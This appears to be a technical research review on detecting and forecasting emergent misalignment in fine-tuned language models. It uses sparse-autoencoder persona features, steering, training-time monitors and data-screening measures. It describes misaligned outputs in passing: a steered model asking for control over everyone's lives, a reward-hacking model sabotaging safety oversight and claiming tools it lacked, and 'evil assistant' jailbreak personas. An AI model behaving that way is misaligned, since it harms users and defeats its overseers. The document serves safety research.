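2. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. A feature's number is its rank, so feature 10 had the tenth largest increase.
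3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tried each of the 40 at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, and recorded the misalignment at the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

Steering takes a lot of compute because each feature requires many sampled answers, so a feature that rose only slightly would never reach the third step, even if its effect were strong.

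Two of the researchers later tried to fix this problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared misaligned and aligned answers that a single fine-tuned model gave to the same prompts. For each feature direction d, they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the projection onto d were set to its average value:

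δ ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, so a feature scores highly if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more probable.

They applied this method to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. More features could steer misalignment among the 100 whose scores differed most between misaligned and aligned answers than among the 100 whose activation increased most. The strongest was a "provocative" feature, most active on heated political argument, which increased misalignment by 53%. It was also the strongest at making a model validate users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Ranking features by their increase in activation therefore misses some that can cause misalignment.

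### The toxic persona and sarcasm features

Feature 10, the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest steering effect in the original study. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. One example from OpenAI is a transcript of two German servicemen in the Second World War laughing about attacks on civilians. Another is fan fiction in which a character plots to trap someone into marriage.

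In conversations with the chat model, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and used another model to identify those that describe a transgressive character for the assistant to play. The feature's peak activation separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature and prompted it to make one wish, it produced a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. These results suggest that the feature represents a type of character rather than the topic of violence, but they don't suggest that GPT-4o was disposed to act like that character.

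Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Feature 89 is most active on long passages of mock advice, such as an article that recommends solving climate change by ignoring it. Feature 31 is most active on reports of sarcastic speech, and feature 55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. The directions of these features are more similar than those of random features, but not identical.

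The features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with feature 31 did. Training on obviously wrong advice made features 31 and 55 more active, while training on subtly wrong advice had more effect on a feature for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers, the behaviour that feature 55 most readily produces. The comparison used only one model per dataset, but it suggests that features could indicate what kind of misbehaviour to expect as well as how much.

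### Separating misaligned models from aligned ones

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct and incorrect data, and the rise in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. They could also classify models accurately from a feature's average activation on a single prompt, especially one from the misalignment test. But they had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it would be on new models.

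The feature did not rise much in one group of models that scored as misaligned. After only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on human-written answers, GPT-4o began to give answers that were graded as misaligned, along with many incoherent ones. This happened even with correct and harmless datasets. When the researchers excluded models with too many incoherent answers, misalignment fell below 1%. They think this training garbled the model's answers and the grader counted some of them as malicious. If so, the behavioural score overstated these models' misalignment, and the feature's small rise was accurate.

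### Early warning

A feature would be more useful if it revealed a problem that the behavioural test had missed. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases by training models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Feature 10 was already substantially more active when only 5% was bad, even though those models scored 0% for misalignment.

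The feature's activation could rise before the score even if both reflected the same gradual change. The activation can increase by any small amount, whereas the score stays at zero until the model gives an answer bad enough for the grader to count.

Also, "early" here means that the warning appears at a lower share of bad data than misalignment does, not that it appears sooner in time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and a model trained on 5% bad data might never become misaligned. A developer could still treat the rise as a reason to inspect the dataset.

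Feature 10 also became more active in a model that scored 0% for misalignment but misbehaved in other ways. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that showed reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by changing or skipping the tests that check the code. The resulting model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often sabotaged safety oversight in test scenarios. Feature 10 was more active in this model than in one trained on honest solutions, but less active than in broadly misaligned models.

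Here the feature helped reveal a real problem that the main test had missed. But steering with feature 10 did not increase the deception about tools, so the feature may accompany that behaviour without causing it. When the researchers repeated their comparison on the cheating model, they found a separate deception feature that did increase it.

The 44 prompts test for a known problem, but early warning matters most for problems nobody has thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of those prompts. Out of 2.1 million features, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an investigator who read descriptions of the top 100 would have seen all four. The other six ranked between 316th and 795th or fell outside the top 1,000.

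This variant still requires the fine-tuned model, and the steering step still requires a test for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that emergent misalignment is a fairly easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and a grader could readily recognise the misbehaviour. After longer and more varied training, a persona feature might not stand out among the other changes.

### Models without safety training

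Wang and colleagues tested whether safety training hides a malicious persona. If it does, a model without that training should already behave maliciously. They used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no training to refuse harmful ones. Before further fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment. Its bad answers fell into a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and did not show general malice. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained model did. Refusal training was therefore probably not what had kept a broad malicious disposition from showing.

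Fine-tuning the helpful-only model on harmless human-written data or on reward-hacking examples had a narrower effect. Its misalignment rose to as much as three times the starting level, but mostly in areas where it had already misbehaved. The training seems to have strengthened an existing disposition. Someone could have used the model's earlier answers to tell where that problem might grow, but not to predict the broad misalignment that followed training on wrong advice.

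Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or cars. Many of the models became significantly misaligned, although they had no example answers to copy. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Before answering, some models wrote reasoning that mentioned a "bad boy persona" or characters from well-known jailbreaks.

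Under reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one, unlike in the GPT-4o experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. If a model already gives some bad answers, the grader has more of them to reward. Existing dispositions may therefore predict the effects of reinforcement learning better than the effects of training on fixed examples.

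The helpful-only models had still been trained to act as assistants, and that training could itself be a mask. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), by Tom Dupré la Tour, examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most, which he called the "assistant persona" feature, is normally very active just before the assistant starts its answer. Restoring its activity by steering reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

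Suppressing many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment in the original model. If losing such features were enough to unmask a malicious character, suppressing them should have brought that character out. Suppressing the assistant persona feature made answers whimsical and abstract. Misaligned persona features, by contrast, could steer models both towards and away from misalignment. These results favour amplification over the simplest form of unmasking, though suppressing a single feature may have left other safeguards in place.

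### Replications in open models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly replicated the findings with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained SAEs with 131,072 features, fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and looked for the features whose directions best matched the drift. The top 200 included features for psychological manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains such as Sauron. A Llama feature for an "evil persona" was most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an evil character. The method was fairly stable across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, with 145 of Llama's top 200 features and 158 of Qwen's appearing in all three.

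The features Arditi and Chen selected also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. A rise in a persona feature's activity is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison model trained on harmless data. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that the chat model normally suppresses these features so strongly that any fine-tuning uncovers them a little, which would be a form of unmasking.

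About 0.5% of the data used to train their SAEs was insecure code and bad medical advice, so the SAEs were not entirely independent of the fine-tuning data either. An SAE trained only on pretraining text and ordinary chats was also good at finding misalignment features, but one trained on pretraining text alone seemed to find fewer. Wang and colleagues had succeeded with pretraining text alone, using a much larger SAE and about 200 times as many tokens.

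In a larger replication in 2026, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. Between 16.67% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice in the same domains. To find features, they compared each misaligned model with the corresponding good-advice model rather than the original, so that changes due only to training on medicine or law would largely cancel out. They read descriptions of the 200 features that had risen most in each domain and picked about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as features for jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm.

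About 20% of the chosen features caused misalignment when the researchers steered the aligned models with them. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3. Steering with it made 62.08% of answers misaligned, compared with a maximum of 35% from fine-tuning. The feature resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature and is most active on prompts that ask for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant.

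Vetter and colleagues also steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same top 200. For each feature, they recorded the highest misalignment rate reached with at most 10% of answers incoherent. Depending on the model, the average was 0.06% to 0.20% for random features and 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen ones. This is a demanding control because the random features had also become more active during harmful training. They did not report it for Gemma 3, so the 62% result lacks this comparison.

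The size of a feature's rise did not correlate with its steering effect. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature ranked only 87th, 120th and 92nd in the three domains. A Gemma 2 feature for sarcastic praise ranked 4th, 4th and 5th, but steering with it produced only 10.42% misaligned answers. All these features ranked in the top 200 in at least one domain, so a rise may still be informative in general. But within the top 200, a feature's description predicted its effect better than its rank did.

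How strongly a feature caused misalignment also did not predict how well subtracting it would remove misalignment. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 from fine-tuned models failed to restore good behaviour across all domains.

### Monitoring a model during training

The comparisons so far use models that have finished training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether directions fixed before fine-tuning could reveal misalignment while it develops. They contrasted system prompts to compute directions in each original model for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten steps of LoRA training, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

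A separate regression model for each language model learned to estimate the misalignment rate from these numbers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it on runs with four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and harmless mathematics, and tested it on three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Of 468 test checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 217 were dangerous, and the monitor missed four of them. Monitors built on other measurements did worse:

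| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Activations of a small SAE with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. So the meaning of the directions mattered, not just their number. The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about OpenAI's method, because an SAE with 256 features is far too small to isolate something as specific as a toxic persona.

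Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor would flag any large change. They trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training did. But the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

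The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the misalignment rate crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had fitted it to the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. To test for advance warning, they could fit it to the rate at a later checkpoint.

The monitor also depends on being fitted on similar training runs. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets and extreme sports from the runs used for fitting, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor fitted on LoRA runs missed about 21.5% under full fine-tuning, where the drift reached its full size within 10 steps instead of building up over about 60. The monitor also failed on models already misaligned at the start. It is mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, when to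 run a full behavioural test.

### From detection to forecasting

Measuring a feature's rise requires a model that has already been at least partly fine-tuned, so it can't provide a forecast before training. Wang and colleagues came closer to a forecast with a test that doesn't need a fine-tuned model: they checked whether steering the original model with feature 10 lowers its loss on a dataset.

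Choosing the features after seeing them rise is a separate problem, which researchers can reduce by testing the features on new cases. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) selected features with the same 44 prompts but measured misalignment on a separate set, and applied features found with financial advice to other domains. Researchers could similarly fix feature 10 and a threshold for its rise, then use them to classify models trained on new datasets. Success would show that the feature is a reliable detector, but not that anyone could have predicted the shift.

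The method is also poorly suited to detecting a newly created disposition because, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, it identifies only existing features that became more or less active. A fixed SAE has to describe any new pattern as a combination of old features or leave it out of the reconstruction. In Arditi and Chen's Qwen model, the best match among the ten features they highlighted had a cosine of 0.141 with the drift. This is well above chance, but it accounts for only about 2% of the drift's squared length. The rest may include other persona features, harmless changes in style and patterns that did not exist before. Researchers could look for new patterns with crosscoders, which learn features from both models together.

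## Forecasts that use a persona direction and the training data

Developers can use a persona direction to forecast the effects of fine-tuning before it begins, because they can already run the original model on the training answers. They can measure how far the model's activations on those answers extend along the direction, or test whether shifting the activations along it would make the answers more likely.

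### The projection difference

Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed using them to screen training data. Their measure, the projection difference, is the average projection of a dataset's answers onto the persona vector, minus the average projection of the model's own answers to the same prompts. Researchers first have the original model answer the prompts in the dataset. They then record the model's activations on both sets of answers and calculate

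D = (m_data − m_own)·v / ‖v‖

where m_data and m_own are the mean activations for the dataset's answers and for the model's own, and v is the persona vector.

Suppose that activations had two dimensions and the vector for "evil" were v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the activations for a dataset's answers have a mean of (3, 4), their projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. If those for the model's own answers have a mean of (2, 1), their projection is 2.0, so the projection difference is 3.0. A benign dataset with the same prompts and a mean of (2.5, 1) has a projection of 2.3 and a projection difference of 0.3. We would therefore forecast that the first dataset would move the model towards the trait much more than the benign one would.

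Without the subtraction, the benign dataset would score almost half as high as the harmful one. Most of the benign dataset's projection comes from features it shares with the model's own answers, such as the subject of the questions. Answers about poisoning may lie further along an "evil" vector than answers about gardening, even if both are good advice.

The subtraction also accounts for what the model already does. If the model's own answers had a mean of (3, 4), the harmful dataset would still have a projection of 5.0, but the difference would be zero. The model's own answers are a natural zero point because training the model on a large random sample of them leaves it unchanged on average. The model's probability for each answer already matches how often that answer occurs in the sample.

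*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests why such a measure might work. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector is a multiple of the persona vector, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering. Real fine-tuning only partly fits this description. Even in Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 LoRA model, movement along the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the drift's squared length.

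Researchers can obtain the persona vector, the dataset and the model's own answers before training, but they still have to choose a layer. D is in units of activation, so they also need results from already fine-tuned models to convert it into an expected trait score. They can rank datasets from low to high risk without this conversion. *Where is the Mind?* reports that persona vectors predict the shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces, and Drake and Eberstadt list the projection difference among the existing tools for screening data.

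A correct ranking would not by itself support unmasking. The projection difference is largest when the dataset shows the trait and the model's own answers do not, so it measures how much the data differ from the model's current behaviour. A better test would compare two models with the same projection difference, only one of which researchers suspect of having a hidden disposition. If the suspected model changed more after fine-tuning, that would be evidence for unmasking.

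The average can also hide differences within a dataset. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while a different 5% produced only 20%. Researchers could calculate D for each selection. If D is a good measure, it should be higher for the more harmful one.

Style may also cause errors. A dataset of blunt, human-written answers might have a high projection difference for "evil" only because chat models are usually polite. Comparing the score with the dataset's scores for other traits would help detect this, and researchers can build the vectors for those traits in bulk. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a trait space built from 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", using the same kind of contrasting instructions. If a dataset scores high on dozens of unrelated traits, its score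 for "evil" is weak evidence of a specific risk.

### Adding the dataset's average activation to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, make forecasts from the model's activations on the training data, without a persona vector. They run the original model on the training examples, average the activations at the last token of each example, and add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. These answers are the forecast. Forecasting took between a tenth and roughly a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

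They tested the method on datasets that shift a model's preferences without mentioning the thing preferred. One dataset, for example, makes a model more likely to name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader, although both people and language models had filtered the examples for any connection to him. The results for the open model Qwen3-14B were mixed:

| Preferred answer | Before training | Forecast | After training |
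|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the forecast for New York City was in the wrong direction. Adding random vectors lowered all four rates, so the successes were probably not a general effect of disturbing the model.

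The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 8 for the added vector and reported the best result. The strength greatly affects the forecast. In one trial with 16 training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 20.2% at a strength of 2 and 1.4% at a strength of 3, where the text had begun to break down. A developer who did not know the outcome could not have told which strength to trust.

The method also barely distinguished insecure code from secure code. It forecast unsafe answers to 44.85% of attack prompts after training on insecure code and 45.05% after training on secure code, up from 40.75% for the original model. The actual rates were 45.40% and 47.85%. Because the rate was higher after training on secure code, this experiment cannot show whether the method would detect emergent misalignment.

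The average activation contains everything the training examples have in common, including their language and format. The projection difference removes much of this by subtracting the activation on the model's own answers and measuring along only one direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues could have used a similar subtraction, but it might also have removed some of the faint signals they wanted to detect.

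### Forecasts from the training loss

Fine-tuning on fixed answers lowers the model's loss on them. This loss is the average of −log p over the answers' tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. Raising p from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, lowers the loss on that token from 1.61 to 1.39. If steering the original model towards a persona makes the training answers more likely, it also lowers the loss, so training may move the model in that direction.

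Steering with a small strength c along a persona direction v of length 1 changes the loss by about c(g·v), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. g·v is the slope of the loss along the persona direction, so if it is negative, steering towards the persona lowers the loss.

One training step changes a layer's output on another prompt by −η g (h·h′). The part of this change along v is −η (g·v)(h·h′), which includes the slope, g·v. If the slope is negative and the two prompts' activations overlap (h·h′ > 0), the step also moves the model towards the persona on the other prompt. The slope changes as the model learns, so this holds only for the first steps.

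Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, without changing its weights, and measuring its loss on each advice dataset. Steering lowered the loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice, which means those answers became more likely. It raised the loss on almost all the datasets of correct advice.

They then used the change in loss to rank incorrect advice above correct advice. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every incorrect item ranks above every correct one. The score was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 prompts. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of incorrect items, which could be as high as two thirds because each subject had two incorrect datasets and one correct one.

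These scores measure how well the method recognises incorrect advice, not how well it predicts the amount of misalignment. The two are closely related in this experiment because incorrect advice made the model misaligned and correct advice did not. But the researchers wrote the incorrect advice deliberately, so a reader could have told the datasets apart. A forecast would be more useful for data whose effect is hard to guess.

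Measuring the loss requires only the original model and the data, but the feature came from models fine-tuned on several of the same datasets. A true forecast would need datasets that were not used to select the feature.

### Drake and Eberstadt's experiments

Drake and Eberstadt used the slope to study when a model takes up a misalignment persona. They trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on two pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. One pair was the original 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, and the other was 7,049 examples each of bad and good medical advice. They later added advice on risky investments and on extreme sports, without harmless counterparts.

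They call the insecure code dataset covert because nothing in its answers signals harm, and the three advice datasets overt because their answers openly recommend harmful actions. To check this, they had 200 answers from each dataset rated for how explicit the harm was.

Drake and Eberstadt trained each model on its dataset once, using the same plain-text format for all of them. They then sampled 800 answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. An open Qwen3 model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's on 97.8% of 678 test answers.

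The persona direction was the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. The misaligned answers came from models that LoRA training had already misaligned, so the direction was not available before fine-tuning.

At the start of training, the instruct model's loss had a slope of −0.52 along this direction for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code. The slope along a random direction was about zero. Moving towards the persona therefore reduced the loss faster for insecure code than for secure code, as the account predicts.

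However, the slope for secure code was 71% as large, and secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned. Most of the slope must come from something the two datasets share, perhaps that the answers are code. A developer who compared insecure code only with a random direction would have overestimated the evidence of risk and wrongly flagged secure code as risky. The slope was also the same, −0.52, before LoRA training, which misaligned the model, and before full fine-tuning, which did not.

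A comparison between model sizes fits the account better. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the slope for insecure code was +0.024, so steering towards the persona did not lower the loss. LoRA training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers in that model, whatever the rank. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and the slopes are not on the same scale because the models' activation spaces differ.

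Drake and Eberstadt also measured the size of the slope after full fine-tuning on each of the four harmful datasets:

| Dataset | Rating for explicit harm | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky investments | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

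The datasets fall in the same order by slope as by misalignment rate. Their order by explicit harm rating is different, because extreme sports has the highest rating but the lowest misalignment rate of the three advice datasets. The slopes therefore reflect something other than how openly harmful the answers are.

This result requires the fine-tuned models, so it is not a forecast. A developer who already had those models could measure misalignment directly. The slopes in the table are unsigned, so they indicate how much the loss still depends on the persona direction, but not which way training would push the model. A comparable forecast would need the slopes at the start of training for all four datasets and a persona direction taken from the original model.

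Four datasets is also a small sample. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to misalignment would rank them correctly about 4% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt describe their ranking as tentative, and most of their results for the advice datasets come from a single training run each.

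A further test on the 7-billion-parameter model gave a less favourable result. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of its answers misaligned, but the slope after training was only 0.013, which on its own would have made the model look fairly safe.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference by proposing a second route to misalignment, besides the persona shortcut that low-rank LoRA takes. On this route, learning the task itself brings the model close to broad misalignment, even though the persona is not a useful shortcut. This explanation fits the results, but it means a small slope cannot rule out misalignment. To use the explanation for forecasting, a developer would need to know in advance which route training will take.

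### Closeness to harmful features

Gouki Minegishi and colleagues made a related proposal in 2026. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, how close a dataset's features are to harmful ones predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. The reasoning is based on superposition, in which a model has more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles to one another. Training that strengthens one feature will therefore also raise the projection onto nearby features.

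Suppose training on careless medical advice moves the activations 10 units along a feature u, and u has a cosine of 0.3 with a toxic feature v. The projection onto v then rises by 3 units, even though no training example involved malice. If the cosine were 0.014, which is typical of random directions, the projection would rise by only 0.14 units.

Researchers can make such a forecast before training if they find the dataset's features in the original model and choose the toxic features without examining fine-tuned models. An accurate forecast would then support the view that fine-tuning amplifies or creates a persona at least as well as the view that it unmasks one, because the dataset's features overlap with the toxic features whether or not the original model was ever disposed to act on the toxic ones.

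Drake and Eberstadt also think closeness matters, but their measure of it was only weakly informative. When they compared the distances of bad medical advice and insecure code, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0002 to 0.036, barely excluding zero. They therefore propose distance as an explanation but rely on the slope of the loss as evidence.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that closeness matters, using distance from the training data instead of from a harmful feature. Li, Dai and colleagues ran the original models on 822 user prompts and measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the training data's average activation. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.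 For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern was not simply present before fine-tuning.

These distances were available before training, but the researchers reported the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after training. The pattern did appear across many layers. It forecasts where misalignment will show more strongly, but not directly how misaligned the model will be overall.

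Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a Python function that returned the same advice. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average, so a forecast should account for the data's format as well as its moral content. Changing the format would also help test the projection difference, which should fall as a result if it measures what drives the shift.

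### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice either only about medicine or in general. Both solutions fit the training data equally well. The narrow one requires the extra condition that the question is medical, and training never rewards this condition because every question in the dataset is medical.

A small example shows which of them gradient descent produces. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first active for every question and the second only for medical ones, so a medical question is h = (2, 1) and any other question is h′ = (2, 0). The model's tendency to give bad advice is w·h, where the weights w start at zero. If training raises this tendency to 1 on medical questions, every update is a multiple of h, so the weights end at w = (0.4, 0.2). The tendency on other questions is then w·h′ = 0.8, although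 the model never trained on them.

The narrow solution is w = (0, 1), which gives a tendency of 1 on medical questions and 0 elsewhere, but this vector is more than twice as long as the one gradient descent found. The overlap between h and h′ is enough to produce the broad result, without any persona or earlier disposition. A real model is far more complicated.

Soligo and colleagues studied this difference in real models in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo's team found that the broad solution has a lower loss and is more stable than the narrow one. *Where is the Mind?* likewise describes moving along the "evil" direction as more efficient than learning specifically to write insecure code.

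Developers can try to make the narrow solution easier by penalizing changes to the model's answers elsewhere. In the example, a strong penalty on the tendency for h′ would push the first weight towards zero. Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty, based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities differ from the original's. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites a comparison of several such methods, none of which prevented broad misalignment while keeping the intended narrow misalignment fully intact.

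Narrow data often have wide effects because the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. A developer can't use this to forecast the effect of a particular dataset, because comparing the losses of the two solutions requires training both. But they could expect some spread by default, and then use the projection difference or the slope to estimate which traits would spread.

### Tests by other researchers

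Li and colleagues tested a method related to the projection difference, but its predictions were unreliable. They used a misalignment direction taken from fine-tuned models rather than a persona vector from the original model. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, just rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine with the original medical direction to 0.46.

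Drake and Eberstadt reached a similar conclusion with their four datasets. They corrected for the uneven spread of activations, which can make unrelated directions look alike. The directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before correction and 0.04 after. The highest corrected value for any pair was 0.27, between code and medical advice. A forecast based on a single misalignment direction may therefore work only for datasets that resemble the one the direction came from.

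Li and colleagues also tested whether the direction could predict small changes in behaviour. They made 200 versions of each of eight questions by adding random tokens at the end, and sampled 30 answers to each version from fine-tuned models. The correlation between the projection and the harmfulness of the answers was 0.69 for one model, 0.34 for another and −0.06 for a third. For paraphrases of the questions, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.24.

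A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' own harmfulness scores did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. Fitting it required the fine-tuned models, so it could predict how they would behave on new wordings but not the effect of training. These tests concern differences between prompts rather than between datasets, and a persona vector from the original model might perform differently. They still show that a direction can steer or summarise misalignment without predicting it reliably.

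A LessWrong post on persona corruption and role miscasting in emergent misalignment compares how several personas move when researchers fine-tune a model. Most of the movement is a single shift that the personas share, and it appears whether or not the training misaligns the model. This is another reason to compare any forecast with one for harmless data.

Researchers could compare these methods on the benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which covers 17 models fine-tuned on 32 datasets and measures 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Forecasters train on the weaker models and must then predict results for stronger models and new datasets, so they cannot choose a direction, layer or strength after seeing the outcome. The paper's best method, which has a language model read the training data, had an AUC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance.

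Chen, Lee and colleagues did not test the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, because many of the test models are proprietary and outsiders cannot access their activations. The projection difference also requires activations. The nearest substitute they used was how often the original model already chose the bad answer on multiple-choice questions. On its own, this starting rate had an AUC of 0.410, so models that misbehaved more before training were, if anything, slightly less likely to get significantly worse. This counts against a simple form of unmasking in which the trait already shows at a low rate before training, although a model that often chooses bad answers also has less room to get worse.

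## Forecasts that use no persona direction

A persona forecast has to beat both random directions and predictors that contain no information about character. A predictor without that information may still succeed because some questions draw bad answers from almost any fine-tuned model. Suppose such a predictor explains 60% of the variation in misalignment, a persona direction alone explains 55%, and the two together explain 62%. The persona direction adds only 2 percentage points to what the other predictor explains, even though it looks useful by itself.

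Researchers have built predictors that don't use a persona direction, working instead from the first training step, the model's activations on test questions, the change in its weights and the text of the training data. If such a predictor works as well as one based on a persona direction, the accuracy of the persona forecast is only weak evidence about whether the model had a malicious tendency before training.

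### The log-probability margin

The first-step forecast that Nadaf made for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct uses gradients alone. It requires a measure of misalignment that responds to tiny changes in the weights. The percentage of misaligned answers does not, because the original model gave none in 400 attempts and a slightly different model would probably also give none. Nadaf therefore compares two fixed answers to each prompt q, a misaligned answer a⁺ and an aligned answer a⁻ of similar length. The log-probability margin is

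M = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)

Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the answer. If the model gives the misaligned answer a log-probability of −120 nats and the aligned one −40, the margin is −80. A rise to −70 would make the misaligned answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the aligned one, but the aligned answer would still be far more likely. The margin can therefore change a lot before behaviour does. Across Nadaf's 195 prompts, the margin averaged about −79 nats before fine-tuning and ranged from −328 to 133.

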